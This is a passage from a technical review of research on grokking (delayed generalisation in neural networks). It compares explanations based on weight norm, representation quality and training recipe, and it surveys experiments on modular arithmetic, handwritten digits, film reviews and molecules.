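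As expected, the weight norm of a transformer learning addition modulo 113 rose while the network memorised, peaked while it was overfitting, and dropped below its starting value when it generalised. For arithmetic, the w₀ in the formula should therefore be the norm after memorising, because the weights grow during that phase. When Liu and colleagues started the network with a slightly smaller norm and held it constant, the delay in generalisation almost disappeared.

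### Comparing addition with handwritten digits

The central evidence for the second view is a pair of experiments in which Liu and colleagues varied the quality of the input representation by hand. For toy addition, each number had a single coordinate. In the good version, the coordinate of k was k itself. In the poor version, it was a random value. They mixed the two in different proportions:

coordinate of k = m × (random value) + (1 − m) × k

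The messiness of the representation, m, is 0 for the perfect line and 1 for random positions. For each combination of messiness and weight norm, they held both fixed and trained only the direction of the decoder's weights for 10,000 steps, then recorded training and test loss.

Training loss depended only weakly on how messy the representation was. With a large enough weight norm, the decoder could fit the training sums almost equally well whether the representation was a line or a set of random positions. Test loss depended strongly on the representation, and the network generalised only when it was orderly. If a network has memorised the training sums with a messy representation, making that representation more orderly would therefore greatly reduce test loss but barely change training loss.

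For digits, the poor version was the raw image, and the good version set every pixel to the value of the label, so an image of a 2 became a square filled with 2s. Liu and colleagues mixed the two in the same way and used all 60,000 training images. This time, training and test loss behaved alike, and neither depended much on messiness. They concluded that raw images are already close to the best representation for the task, so a network can generalise without first finding a better one.

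The addition results also suggest how a network eventually escapes from memorising. At first its norm is large, its training loss is near zero and its representation hardly changes. Weight decay shrinks the norm until the training loss is about to rise. From that point, the network can go on shrinking without losing accuracy on the training set only if its representation becomes more orderly, because an orderly representation needs less norm. The network therefore moves slowly along this boundary, with its norm and its messiness falling together. If L is the total fall in the logarithm of the norm, h the fall in messiness and θ the steepness of the boundary, the delay is

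t = (L + h tan θ) / (ηγ)

where t now counts steps. The first term, L/(ηγ), is the earlier formula. The second is the extra time spent improving the representation. With more training data the boundary is less steep, so this part is shorter. In the toy task, a boundary led all the way to the generalising solution with 45 or 55 training sums, but not with 25 or 35.

This extra term could explain the running example. Its training set contained a smaller share of the table than the one in Truong and colleagues' runs, so its boundary should be steeper and the slow phase longer. However, no one has measured θ or h for that network, and Liu and colleagues call the whole path a thought experiment. It assumes that the decoder adapts almost instantly and that the representation moves in a straight line from random to ordered, and they acknowledge that both assumptions may fail in real training.

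The second view also explains slow progress differently. On the first view, progress is slow because the parts of a rule are useless until they work together. On the second, a partly learned representation already helps in toy addition, since every parallelogram lets the network answer some unseen sums, but it barely lowers the training loss because the network has already memorised the training sums. The two explanations are compatible, and both may apply to a transformer that has to learn how to add as well as how to represent the numbers, whereas the toy network has addition built in.

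### Weaknesses of the comparison

The digit experiment used 60,000 images, but Liu and colleagues produced grokking on digits with only 1,000. They found that with few images, training error stays low over a range of norms where test error is high, as the L and U picture requires. With the full dataset, this range narrows and may vanish. A large training set rules out most ways of fitting the data that fail on new images, so test loss should depend less on the representation, whatever the task. The addition experiment used at most a few dozen sums, so separating the effect of the task from that of the amount of data would require repeating the digit experiment with 1,000 images.

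The good digit representation also came from the labels, so it reveals the answers, including those for the test images. The same is true of addition, though less obviously. If 5 has coordinate 5 and 9 has coordinate 9, the decoder receives 14 and only has to learn which output stands for 14. The digit result is useful as an upper limit. Even with the answer encoded in every pixel, test loss on the full dataset hardly improved, so a better representation could not have helped much. But a network could produce such an image only after classifying the digit, so the experiment can't show how much the representations that networks actually learn contribute to their accuracy.

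The poor representations were also not equally poor. Random coordinates contain no information about which numbers are close together, whereas two raw images of a 2 usually share many inked pixels. An equally poor representation of digits would assign every image a random code, and no network could then classify a new image. The layers above the raw pixels could also learn their own features. The comparison shows that images reach a network in a much more useful form than arithmetic symbols do. That may well explain the difference in grokking, but the form of the input depends on how researchers encode the two tasks as well as on the tasks themselves.

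### Is the weight norm the cause?

There is reason to doubt that any particular weight norm makes a network generalise. Many networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. In such a network without biases, doubling all the weights in one layer and halving those in the next leaves every answer the same but usually changes the norm. So the norm can't determine whether a given solution is correct on unseen examples, though it can affect which solutions training finds and how fast.

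Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, tested the idea on 1,000 handwritten digits with starting weights eight times the standard size. Golechha added a reward for large weights to the loss instead of a penalty, and the network still grokked even though its weight norm kept rising. The reward's coefficient was only 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, but Adam rescales gradients, so even a very small one can noticeably change the weights once the training loss is flat. Golechha concluded that the norm is correlated with grokking but doesn't cause it. The experiment shows that a falling norm isn't necessary on this task, but it used only one setting, found by manual search, and doesn't establish whether the norm affects the length of the delay.

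Arithmetic networks can also generalise while their weight norm rises. In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters*, Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) replaced weight decay with penalties that favour other kinds of simplicity, such as few non-zero weights. Networks learning addition modulo 97 still grokked, and with the penalty on non-zero weights, their weight norm grew as they generalised. They also proved that, under certain conditions, the delay is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the strength of the penalty, for any penalty that favours a generalising solution. The 1/γ result is therefore sound but less specific than it first appeared, because we would expect it whenever a network fits its training set quickly and a weak pressure then moves it slowly towards a simpler solution.

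A falling norm is also not always enough. In one of Notsawo and colleagues' tasks, the network had to recover a list of 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from fewer than 100 measurements. With large starting weights and weight decay alone, its error dropped abruptly and late, as in grokking, but it never found the right list. The smallest weights that fitted the measurements were spread over many entries, so shrinking the norm led to the wrong answer.

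The most informative test holds the weight norm fixed. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on 40% of the addition table modulo 59. Without intervention, the networks generalised when their norm had fallen to about 54.6. The researchers then repeated the runs, but once each network had memorised the training data, they rescaled its weights at every step to keep the norm at a chosen multiple of 54.6.

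| Norm held at | Multiple of the usual value | Median steps to 90% test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 |

Networks generalised at all four norms, so the norm did not need to fall to a critical value first. But over most of the range, raising the norm by a tenth of the usual value roughly doubled the time they took to generalise. By comparison, increasing the learning rate eightfold shortened the time by a factor of between 1.7 and 3.2. Rescaling the weights once and then letting them change freely made little difference, because the norm soon drifted back.

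None of the networks held at 1.3 times the usual norm generalised within 20,000 steps, but most did within 30,000. Anyone who stopped at 20,000 steps would have concluded that this norm prevents generalisation. Liu and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps at each point of their toy addition experiment, so the high test loss at large norms in their U-shaped curve may partly reflect how long they trained.

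Truong and colleagues also explain why other researchers have seen what looks like a threshold in the norm. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) reports that five networks of the same width had similar norms when they generalised, even when they took very different times to do so. Truong and colleagues found the same regularity in their unconstrained runs. They interpret this as simply the norm that weight decay has reached by the time the network generalises, which shifts when the strength of the decay changes. The effect of the norm also depends on the architecture. It was weak in a transformer with layer normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network and so cancels much of the effect of larger weights. The effect was strong again when they removed layer normalisation.

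In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) object to both the weight norm and orderly number vectors as explanations, because they regard each as one of several ways for a network to be simple. To measure simplicity more generally, they rounded and simplified a network's weights as far as possible without changing its loss by more than a set amount, then measured the size of the compressed file. In networks learning arithmetic modulo 113, this size rose during memorisation and fell as the network generalised. Only networks with weight decay or another constraint on their weights generalised, while those without one stayed complex. The experiment therefore doesn't show that complexity controls the delay independently of the norm, but the compressed size offers a way to describe the change that would also cover Notsawo and colleagues' results.

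The slow phase after memorising is the part of the theory that has held up best. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* derives it mathematically for weak weight decay. Training first reaches a solution that fits the data, then drifts among such solutions towards a smaller norm over a time proportional to 1/γ. This drift improves test accuracy if the solutions with smaller norms also generalise, which they usually do on arithmetic.

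The claim about representations doesn't depend on the norm being the cause. In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) trained one transformer on arithmetic modulo 113 until it generalised, then used it as the teacher for a second transformer learning arithmetic modulo 107. The student learned to match both the correct answers and the teacher's output probabilities. With 20% of the table, it generalised quickly without weight decay, and its norm rose. Without the teacher, it had still not generalised after 30,000 steps. Singh and colleagues think the teacher passed on a representation of the operation that works for either modulus. This fits the second view, but the teacher's probabilities also contain information that the correct answers don't, and the researchers did not separate the two effects.

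## The third view: the training recipe matters more than the data

On the third view, a network groks when its initial features suit the task badly and barely change early in training, but a weak force changes them later. The network first fits its training examples with the features it has, then generalises once it has better ones. The length of the delay depends mainly on the training recipe, which includes the size of the starting weights, the scale of the outputs, the learning rate and the weight decay. If this is right, changing the recipe should be enough to produce grokking on images or prevent it on arithmetic.

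### Lazy and rich training

An update that corrects a network's answer to one example also shifts its answers to others, because they all depend on the same weights. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, records how large these shifts are. For two examples x and x′, it is

K(x, x′) = sum over all weights of (slope for x) × (slope for x′)

where the slope is the rate at which the output changes as that weight increases. If the same weights push both outputs in the same direction, K is large, and learning one example changes the answer to the other. If the two outputs depend on different weights, K is near zero. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derives the rule that follows for gradient descent. The output for x changes at a rate proportional to the average, over the training examples, of K(x, x′) times the error on x′. Apart from its random starting value, the answer to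 an unseen example therefore comes entirely from the training examples to which K connects it.

The kernel usually changes during training because the slopes depend on the weights. Training is lazy when the weights move so little that K stays almost constant. A lazy network can still fit its training set, but only by recombining the features it started with. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change K, so the network learns new features. Very wide networks tend to train lazily, and at infinite width the kernel never changes.

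Large starting weights have a similar effect. A network with two weights, u and v, and the output uvx has the kernel (u² + v²)xx′. If both weights start at 100, each has to grow by only 0.005 to raise uv by 1, and the kernel changes by 0.01%. If both start at 0.1, each has to grow to about 1 for the same increase in uv, and the kernel becomes about a hundred times larger.

### Laziness and alignment

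Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that a network memorises while training is lazy and generalises when training turns rich. They controlled laziness by multiplying the network's output by a constant, α. With a large α, the network can fit the training set with tiny changes to its weights, so its features hardly change.

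They also controlled alignment, which measures how well the initial kernel matches the labels. With two classes, alignment is high when K is larger for pairs of examples from the same class than for pairs from different classes. A network with high alignment can generalise using its initial features.

In the paper's main task, each input was a list of D random numbers, and the target was half the square of one hidden weighted sum of them. A network limited to its initial features needs about D²/(2ε) examples to learn this, where ε sets how strongly those features respond to squares. A network that can learn new features needs a number of examples that grows only roughly in proportion to D. With D = 100 and ε = 0.5, the first network needs about 10,000 examples, while the second might need hundreds. Between these amounts, a network has to learn features to generalise, and a lazy network learns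 them late. With too few examples it never generalises, and with very many, training and test loss fall together.

Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent without weight decay. A larger α lengthened the delay, and a small enough α removed it. Worse alignment also lengthened the delay, but those networks ended with a lower test loss because they had to learn better features. The weight norm rose during training, as it did when a two-layer network grokked addition modulo 23 without weight decay. Both results are evidence that grokking doesn't require a falling norm.

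These results suggest another explanation for how Liu, Michaud and Tegmark produced grokking by enlarging the starting weights. Large weights may delay generalisation because they make training lazy. Kumar and colleagues found that multiplying the starting weights of a two-layer network by σ had about the same effect as multiplying its output by σ². To test the explanation, they repeated the earlier experiment on handwritten digits, keeping the enlarged starting weights and changing only α. Grokking disappeared at α = 0.0001.

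They also almost removed the delay from the transformer in the running example by setting α to 0.15, but this result is harder to interpret. When they changed α, they divided the learning rate by α² to keep the speed of early training the same. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) shows that this correction works for squared error and plain gradient descent, but not for the transformer's logarithmic loss and AdamW optimiser. At α = 0.15, the rule makes the learning rate 44 times higher. In AdamW, a higher learning rate also makes weight decay shrink the weights faster. Either the higher learning rate or the faster weight decay could shorten the delay.

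When Singh, Misra and Orvieto kept the learning rate fixed, the effect reversed, and a smaller α slowed grokking. They also found that the transformer's features changed throughout training. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) likewise reports that representations improve before test accuracy jumps. The lazy-to-rich account is therefore well supported for small networks trained by plain gradient descent, but doubtful for the transformer in the running example.

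### A sharp switch between two solutions

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, analysed what happens when large starting weights meet weak weight decay. Suppose that a network's starting weights are α times some standard setting, where α now scales the weights instead of the output, and that weight decay has strength λ. While the weights are large, a slight change in their proportions is enough to fit the training set. The network then keeps roughly its original proportions while weight decay shrinks it, so its weights at time t are close to αe^(−λt) times the standard setting. Once this factor has fallen to about 1, slight changes are no longer enough, and the proportions have to change substantially. This happens at about

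t = ln(α)/λ

This is Liu and colleagues' formula with α in place of w₀/w_c, but the explanation differs. Here the network leaves the lazy regime at that time, and no particular weight norm has to be good for generalisation.

Lyu and colleagues proved that, for classification, the network just before the switch acts as the classifier with the widest margin that its initial features allow. The margin is the smallest lead that the right answer has on any training example, for a given size of weights. They also proved that just after the switch, the network approaches a solution that satisfies the necessary conditions for the widest margin when the features can change too. As α grows, the switch takes up a smaller fraction of the total time, which would explain why it looks sudden.

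The predicted pattern appeared in a two-layer network trained on 40% of the addition table modulo 97. The network fitted the training set within about a million steps and generalised after roughly ten times as many. Larger starting weights or weaker weight decay lengthened the delay.

In another experiment, a model had to fill in a 97 × 97 multiplication table (ordinary, not modular) from 5% of its entries. The theory predicts that a lazy model will put 0 in every missing cell. After the switch, the model should be biased toward the simplest table that fits the given entries, and a multiplication table is very simple because each entry is one row value times one column value. The model fitted the given entries in about 10 steps, but its error on the missing ones dropped only after about a million steps.

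The proof does not guarantee grokking. Xu and colleagues point out that a solution can satisfy the necessary conditions without having the widest margin, so training might still end at a solution that generalises badly.

### How weight decay could improve the features

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) argues that weight decay always leaves some error, and that this error keeps training the features after the network gets every training answer right. The theory covers networks trained with squared error to output 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. Such a network can have perfect accuracy even when its outputs are far from these targets, because the right answer only has to score highest.

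The values of K for all pairs of training examples form a matrix. Each eigenvector of this matrix is a pattern of outputs. While the kernel is fixed, training corrects each pattern independently, at a speed set by its eigenvalue, Λ. A large Λ means the current features can express the pattern easily.

Two forces act on each pattern. If a share s of the target is still missing, training pushes the output towards the target with strength Λs. Weight decay pulls the other share, 1 − s, back towards zero with strength Dλ(1 − s). Here λ is the weight decay relative to the scale of the loss, and D describes how outputs respond to the size of the weights, so that doubling every weight multiplies the outputs by 2 to the power D. For a two-layer ReLU network without biases, D is 2. The forces balance when Λs = Dλ(1 − s), which gives

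s = Dλ/(Λ + Dλ)

With D = 2 and λ = 0.01, about 2% of the target is missing when Λ = 1, 17% when Λ = 0.1, and 67% when Λ = 0.01. So most of the missing output is in patterns that the current features express poorly.

This missing output then changes the kernel. For a single pattern in a two-layer network, Pracher and colleagues derive the approximate equation

dΛ/dt = 2λ × [ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ]

where y is the amount of the pattern in the target and a measures how strongly an error in the pattern improves the features for it. The first term in the brackets is growth driven by the missing output, and the second is shrinkage due to weight decay. In modular addition, the relevant patterns are the waves of the Fourier solution. A wave that belongs to the answer grows stronger, while a pattern with y = 0 fades.

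The whole process takes time proportional to 1/λ, because λ multiplies both terms. The number of steps is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay. The strength Λ settles at √(λ² + ay) − λ. If ay = 1, this is 0.99 for λ = 0.01 and 0.41 for λ = 1. If the network needed a strength of 0.8 to answer unseen examples, it would generalise late with the weaker decay and never with the stronger one.

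To test these predictions, Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 two-layer networks on addition modulo 23 for 24,000 steps each, covering 84 learning rates and 90 strengths of weight decay. With a low learning rate and weak decay, the networks only memorised. With more of either, they grokked, and the boundary lay roughly where the learning rate times the weight decay was constant. Very strong decay made networks stop fitting the training set or never fit it, and very high learning rates made training unstable. Among the networks that grokked, the time at which test accuracy began to rise was inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay. A grid of 1,890 small transformers showed a similar layout and the same relationship for timing, even though the theory's assumption about rescaling doesn't hold for them.

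The grids confirm the timing better than the mechanism. Pracher and colleagues fitted the parameters of their theoretical boundary to the observed one. The fitted starting strength and threshold differ by only 0.03%, and the researchers acknowledge that the fit doesn't show how much the features actually grew. They also assume that a is positive and roughly constant, and that the patterns don't interact. More direct evidence comes from a network learning addition modulo 97. Wave patterns in its kernel became clearer between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had levelled off for much of that time.

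### Delay without feature learning

Pracher and colleagues acknowledge that the same timing occurs in models whose features never change. Xu and colleagues proved this for ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of fixed features with weight decay. Suppose a model has two features, the right answer is always 0, and the second feature happens to be 0 in every training example. Training soon brings the first weight to 0, and the model then fits the training set perfectly. The second weight doesn't affect the training loss, so only weight decay shrinks it. Until that weight is small, the model gets any unseen example wrong if the second feature isn't 0.

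A model with more features than training examples always has some combinations of weights that the examples don't constrain. Xu and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions on the data, such a model fits its training set early, performs badly on unseen examples long afterwards, and eventually reaches an arbitrarily small error on them. Weak enough weight decay can make the delay arbitrarily long. They describe this as the first proof to cover all three stages. In experiments with small ReLU networks, the delay depended on the training settings in qualitatively the same way.

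Linear models can grok without weight decay too. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, trained one to imitate another on random inputs. By chance, the training examples vary little in some directions. An error in such a direction barely affects the training loss, so training corrects it slowly, but it counts fully towards the test loss. If r is the number of inputs divided by the number of training examples, and r is below 1, the delay is approximately

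ln(1/(1 − √r)) / (2η(1 − √r)²)

where η is the learning rate. With 1,000 inputs and a learning rate of 0.01, this gives about 700 steps for 2,000 examples and about 56,000 steps for 1,111 examples.

Levi and colleagues counted an answer as correct when its squared error fell below a fixed threshold. Training loss crosses the threshold before test loss, so test accuracy jumps late. Both losses fall smoothly, and nothing in the model changes suddenly at that point, so the researchers conclude that the jump comes from how they defined accuracy.

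*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) reports grokking in linear models and in Gaussian processes, which predict an answer from the answers to similar examples. Adding irrelevant inputs could lengthen the delay. The Gaussian processes show that a delay doesn't require a neural network, though they aren't strictly fixed-feature models, because training adjusted their measure of similarity. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) finds that a linear classifier can grok without weight decay when a straight boundary can almost separate its training examples from the origin. When a boundary can fully separate them, the model overfits and never generalises.

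*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* analyzes slow norm reduction mathematically. The analysis applies to linear models and to many models that learn features, and it doesn't require training to be lazy at first. In one experiment, a model was trained to fill in a 20 × 20 table, the sum of three simple patterns, from half of its entries. The model first fitted the known entries with many patterns. Much later, weight decay removed all but three, and the error on the hidden entries fell.

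These results weaken the first two views as general explanations of grokking. A linear model can generalise late even though it has no rule whose parts must all work together and no representation to improve.

However, the linear results don't explain how a network learns arithmetic, because they assume suitable features already exist. Suppose a linear model receives two numbers, a and b, as separate symbols and scores each possible answer by adding one contribution from a and one from b. Over the whole addition table, the correct answers have the same total score as the answers that are one too high, so the model can't rank the correct answer first for every pair. A network has to learn features that combine the two numbers, and Nanda and colleagues saw such features grow during the plateau. The first two views can still explain why learning them takes so long.

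### Is grokking the result of a bad recipe?

Quintin Pope once thought that grokking could reveal how networks generalise, but later came to see it as a consequence of "moderately bad training setups". In such a setup, the network first memorises, and some weak pressure towards simpler solutions eventually moves it to one that generalises. Pope attributes the difference between datasets to researchers having tuned their recipes, including the starting weights, extensively for handwritten digits but not for arithmetic. Pope therefore doubted that studying grokking would reveal much about well-trained systems. Xu and colleagues similarly conclude from their proof that grokking results from specific training conditions rather than an inherent failing of deep learning.

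Pope also claimed to have avoided grokking on modular arithmetic by turning off weight decay, using a low learning rate, training on all the examples at every step and calculating the loss more precisely. When a commenter asked whether this had removed the delay or prevented generalisation, Pope replied that it had prevented generalisation, at least for the 30,000 steps of the run. Training on batches of 50 examples, which makes the updates noisier, was enough for the network to generalise within that time. So Pope's recipe avoided grokking by removing the pressure that corrects memorisation.

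It is harder to remove the delay and still have the network generalise. Two ways came up in the discussion: starting with the number vectors of a network that has already grokked, and limiting the weight norm, as Liu and colleagues had done. Another commenter asked whether engineers should aim for grokking to improve performance. Pope advised them to aim for immediate generalisation, and added that most ways of speeding up grokking are ordinary good practice, such as adding data and tuning the training settings.

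Singh, Misra and Orvieto found that a small change in a network's design can greatly alter the delay before it generalises, even when the data and the kind of solution stay the same, which supports part of this view. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113 and changed only where the network used layer normalisation. The network generalised fastest when it normalised the signals entering its middle layer, and more slowly with no normalisation. When it normalised only the signals that set its attention weights, it failed to generalise within 10,000 epochs. In the four main versions, the delay varied widely, but every network learned a Fourier solution.

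Tuning alone may explain why the usual recipes work well on digits, but it doesn't explain why arithmetic needs a different one.

### Why the data still matter

Kumar and colleagues' own experiments show that the data also matter. In one experiment, they gave a network random inputs and used eigenvectors of its initial kernel as labels, ranked from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. With the first eigenvector, alignment was high, and training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked. With the 100th, it fitted the training set but never generalised. The inputs, network and recipe were the same each time, so the labels caused the difference.

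Lyu and colleagues reversed the usual order by changing the data. When the labels suited the early solution, a linear network trained on 32 examples quickly reached 100% test accuracy. With further training, it switched to the late solution and its test accuracy fell to nearly 50%, an effect they call "misgrokking". Large starting weights and small weight decay can therefore delay generalisation on one dataset and undo it on another.

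The initial kernel may also explain why arithmetic and images differ under ordinary recipes. Suppose that a wide network with random weights has a separate input for each possible value of a and of b. Its initial kernel depends only on how many numbers two sums share in the same position. An update on 40 + 50 therefore affects 41 + 49, which has the same answer, just as much as 41 + 48, which has a different one. The kernel connects 41 + 49 most strongly to other sums that share one of its numbers in the same position, such as 41 + 48 and 40 + 49, and all of these have different answers from 41 + 49. Pracher and colleagues cite work by Mohamadi and colleagues showing that a kernel with this kind of symmetry can need many more examples of modular addition than a network that learns features. With digits, images that share many inked pixels usually have the same label, so the initial kernel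 is already useful.

This brings the third view close to the second, since in both a network starts with a poor representation of arithmetic and a fairly good one of images. The recipe affects how long the network keeps its initial features, but whether those features are good enough depends on the data. It is therefore too strong to claim that the recipe matters more than the data in explaining why grokking is stronger on arithmetic than on digits.

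Pracher and colleagues tested directly whether early alignment affects the delay. They trained 40 pairs of networks on addition modulo 97. The two networks in each pair had the same starting weights and data, but for the first 3,000 steps one had an extra penalty that pushed its kernel towards that of a trained network. After that, both trained the same way. Networks took an average of 20,200 steps to reach 50% test accuracy without the penalty and about 13,500 with it. Better early features therefore shortened the delay by about a third, although the penalty may also have affected training in other ways.

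The data can cause a delay even in a plain linear classifier. In *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026) trained one without weight decay or large starting weights. Late in training, the examples closest to the boundary between the classes dominate the updates. If one class has more of these examples, they push the boundary away from its best position. This error shrinks only as the weights grow, and they grow slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. The length of the delay therefore depends on which examples happen to be in the training set.

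*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* shows how the data and the training recipe can interact. In its model, one input always identifies the right class, but its size is only ε, while hundreds of irrelevant inputs are much larger. The model first fits much of the training set using the irrelevant inputs. Learning the useful input then takes time roughly proportional to 1/ε, even without weight decay. Weight decay can also prevent the model from learning it at all. With 400 examples and 360 irrelevant inputs, a weight decay of 0.001 stopped the model from generalising when ε was 0.01, but the model grokked at every weight decay tested when ε was 0.1.

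## Whether images, reviews and molecules really show grokking

Several teams have made networks generalise late on images, film reviews and molecules. To cause this delay, most of them started from unusually large weights and trained on a small part of the available data. The delay may not have the same cause as on arithmetic, because on handwritten digits training seems to first damage features that were already useful.

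### The 2022 demonstrations

Liu and colleagues used their L and U curves to choose settings where a delay should appear, with little data and larger starting weights than standard.

| Data | Network | Training examples | Starting weights | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | three layers, 200 units wide | 1,000 of 60,000 | 9 times standard in one set of runs | varied |
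| Film reviews (IMDb) | two-layer LSTM, which reads a text word by word | 1,000 of 50,000 | 6 times standard | 1 |
| Molecules (QM9) | graph network, which passes information between neighbouring atoms | 200 of about 134,000 | 3 times standard | none |

The digit network learned to output 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the other nine, with squared error as the loss. It fitted its 1,000 images quickly, and its accuracy on unseen images jumped much later. The delay grew rapidly as the training set shrank toward a minimum size, as it does on arithmetic. Standard starting weights produced no delay.

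A reviewer suspected that this result depended on squared error, so Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with cross-entropy, the logarithmic loss that classifiers normally use. They found that networks generalised over a wider range of weight norms with this loss, and they multiplied the starting weights by 100 to delay generalisation. Test accuracy rose to between 30 and 40% early in training, stayed there for a long time and then climbed to about 75%. Guessing gives 10% on digits, so the network had already learned something useful before the plateau. Liu and colleagues still count the run as grokking because of the late improvement, but they acknowledge that it is less clean.

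In the review task, the network had to classify reviews as positive or negative using only the 1,000 most frequent words. It fitted its training reviews within about 100 steps but did not start to improve on unseen ones until about step 1,000. The improvement was more gradual than on arithmetic or digits, and Liu and colleagues describe the signal as weak. With standard starting weights, the network generalised early and improved little after fitting the training set. But that run had no weight decay, while the delayed run had strong weight decay, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of larger starting weights.

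The molecule experiment has a better control, because neither run used weight decay. The network predicted polarisability, which measures how easily an electric field shifts a molecule's electrons. With enlarged starting weights, test loss dropped sharply at around step 10,000, a delay that did not occur with standard weights. Something other than weight decay must have moved the first network to a better solution, and Liu and colleagues attribute this to a bias built into the training method. Because the network predicts a number instead of a category, the evidence is a fall in loss, and there is no accuracy curve to compare with arithmetic.

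With larger training sets, training and test error on reviews and molecules depended on the weight norm in nearly the same way, so enlarging the weights could not delay generalization through a mismatch between the two errors.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, still cites these demonstrations as evidence that grokking occurs beyond algorithmic tasks. The curves do show grokking, but all three examples used altered training recipes.

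### Later experiments on digits

Golechha reproduced the delay on digits and reviews with almost the same recipes, and found that dropout, a common training technique, removed it. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. With 30% dropout in each layer, the digit network generalised without a delay, even though its starting weights were still eight times the standard size.

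Golechha also looked for quantities that follow the late improvement more closely than the weight norm does. One of them, called absolute weight entropy, is

H = −sum over all weights of |w| × log |w|

and it summarises how large the weights are and how widely their sizes are spread. On digits, H stayed level while the network was overfitting and fell sharply as it generalised. It did so both in the usual run, where the weight norm fell, and in the run where Golechha's reward for large weights made the norm rise. A second measure, the share of units with outputs near zero, levelled off just before test accuracy rose. A third tracks how much the outputs change when a random tenth of a layer's weights are set to zero. Such measures may help to detect grokking, but they are correlations, mostly from one small digit network, and don't show what caused the delay.

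*Deep Grokking* (Fan, Pascanu and Jaggi, 2024) extended the digit experiment to networks with 4, 8 and 12 layers, again with starting weights eight times the standard size. With 5,000 training images, the deeper networks took longer to fit the training set and showed a more pronounced delay before generalising. With 7,000 images, the 4-layer network had no significant delay. In the two deeper networks, test accuracy first rose together with training accuracy, then rose again after training accuracy had reached its maximum. Only the second rise resembles grokking, and it began when the networks could already classify many unseen digits.

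Fan and colleagues conclude that deep networks are more susceptible to grokking, but their experiment doesn't separate the effect of depth from the effect of oversized starting outputs. Multiplying the initial weights by eight moves a deep network much further from a normal initialization than it moves a shallow one. In a ReLU network without biases, it multiplies the output by 8 for every layer, or by about 4,000 with 4 layers and 69 billion with 12.

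The strength of weight decay had an irregular effect. With 2,000 images, the weakest setting prevented generalisation, the middle one produced grokking and the strongest produced two stages. With 5,000 images, the middle and strongest settings produced the same patterns, but the network generalised without a delay at the weakest setting. A formula in which the delay shrinks as weight decay gets stronger would not predict this. Fan and colleagues also found that weight norms followed almost the same path for different training-set sizes, although the networks generalised at different times.

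*Grokking in the Ising Model* (2025) reports a related result on simulated data from a simple model of a magnet, in which many small spins each point up or down. The network did not grok with default starting weights and no weight decay. The paper attributes the internal changes that accompany grokking to a combination of weight decay and the size of the starting weights.

### Do representations improve during the delay?

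In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues examined whether late generalisation on digits comes from the same internal changes as on arithmetic. They divided each network into two parts:

output = W φ(x)

The encoder, φ, contains every layer except the last and turns an input x into a representation. The readout, W, is the last layer and turns that representation into a score for each possible answer. A network can fail on unseen examples because its representation is poor or because its readout computes the wrong scores from a good one. Test accuracy alone is not enough to tell which of these caused the failure.

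A linear probe helps to distinguish a poor representation from a poor readout. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a new readout on the same training examples, using strong weight decay to discourage memorising. If the probe does much better than the network on unseen examples, the representation contains useful information that the network's own readout isn't using. If the probe also does badly, the representation is likely to be at fault.

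They also measured how robustly the representation separates different answers, using a quantity called the critical dimension. Each example can be pictured as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where the points form one cloud for each correct answer. The clouds are then projected onto a random space with fewer dimensions. The critical dimension is roughly the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary can still separate the clouds in at least half of these projections. A low value means that the clouds usually stay separable even in a few random dimensions, so a readout can tell the answers apart without finding one special direction.

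A two-dimensional example from the paper shows why this adds to what a probe measures. Two clouds of points have centres on opposite sides of a straight boundary, each 2 units from it, and the points have a standard deviation of 1 across it. The best boundary classifies 97.7% of the points correctly, however far they stretch along it. If the points are instead classified by projecting them onto a line at 45 degrees to the best direction, the accuracy is still 97.5% when the standard deviation along the boundary is 0.2, but it falls to 65% when that standard deviation is 5.

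### Steady improvement on algorithmic tasks

Chou and colleagues applied these measures to three algorithmic tasks. The first was addition modulo 113, and the second was combining two permutations of five objects. In the third, the network received 40 values, each +1 or −1, and had to output the product of three specific values without being told which three. They trained a plain feed-forward network and a transformer on each task, from three random starts. The transformer clearly grokked the third task from only one of the three starts.

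The critical dimension generally fell throughout training, including while test accuracy was flat. Across the six combinations of task and network, 20 to 80% of the total fall on training examples came before test accuracy started to rise, as did 5 to 50% of the fall on unseen examples. The representation was therefore already improving while test accuracy stayed low, which contradicts a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account. But where only 5% of the improvement on unseen examples came before the rise, most of the useful reorganisation happened during it or afterwards.

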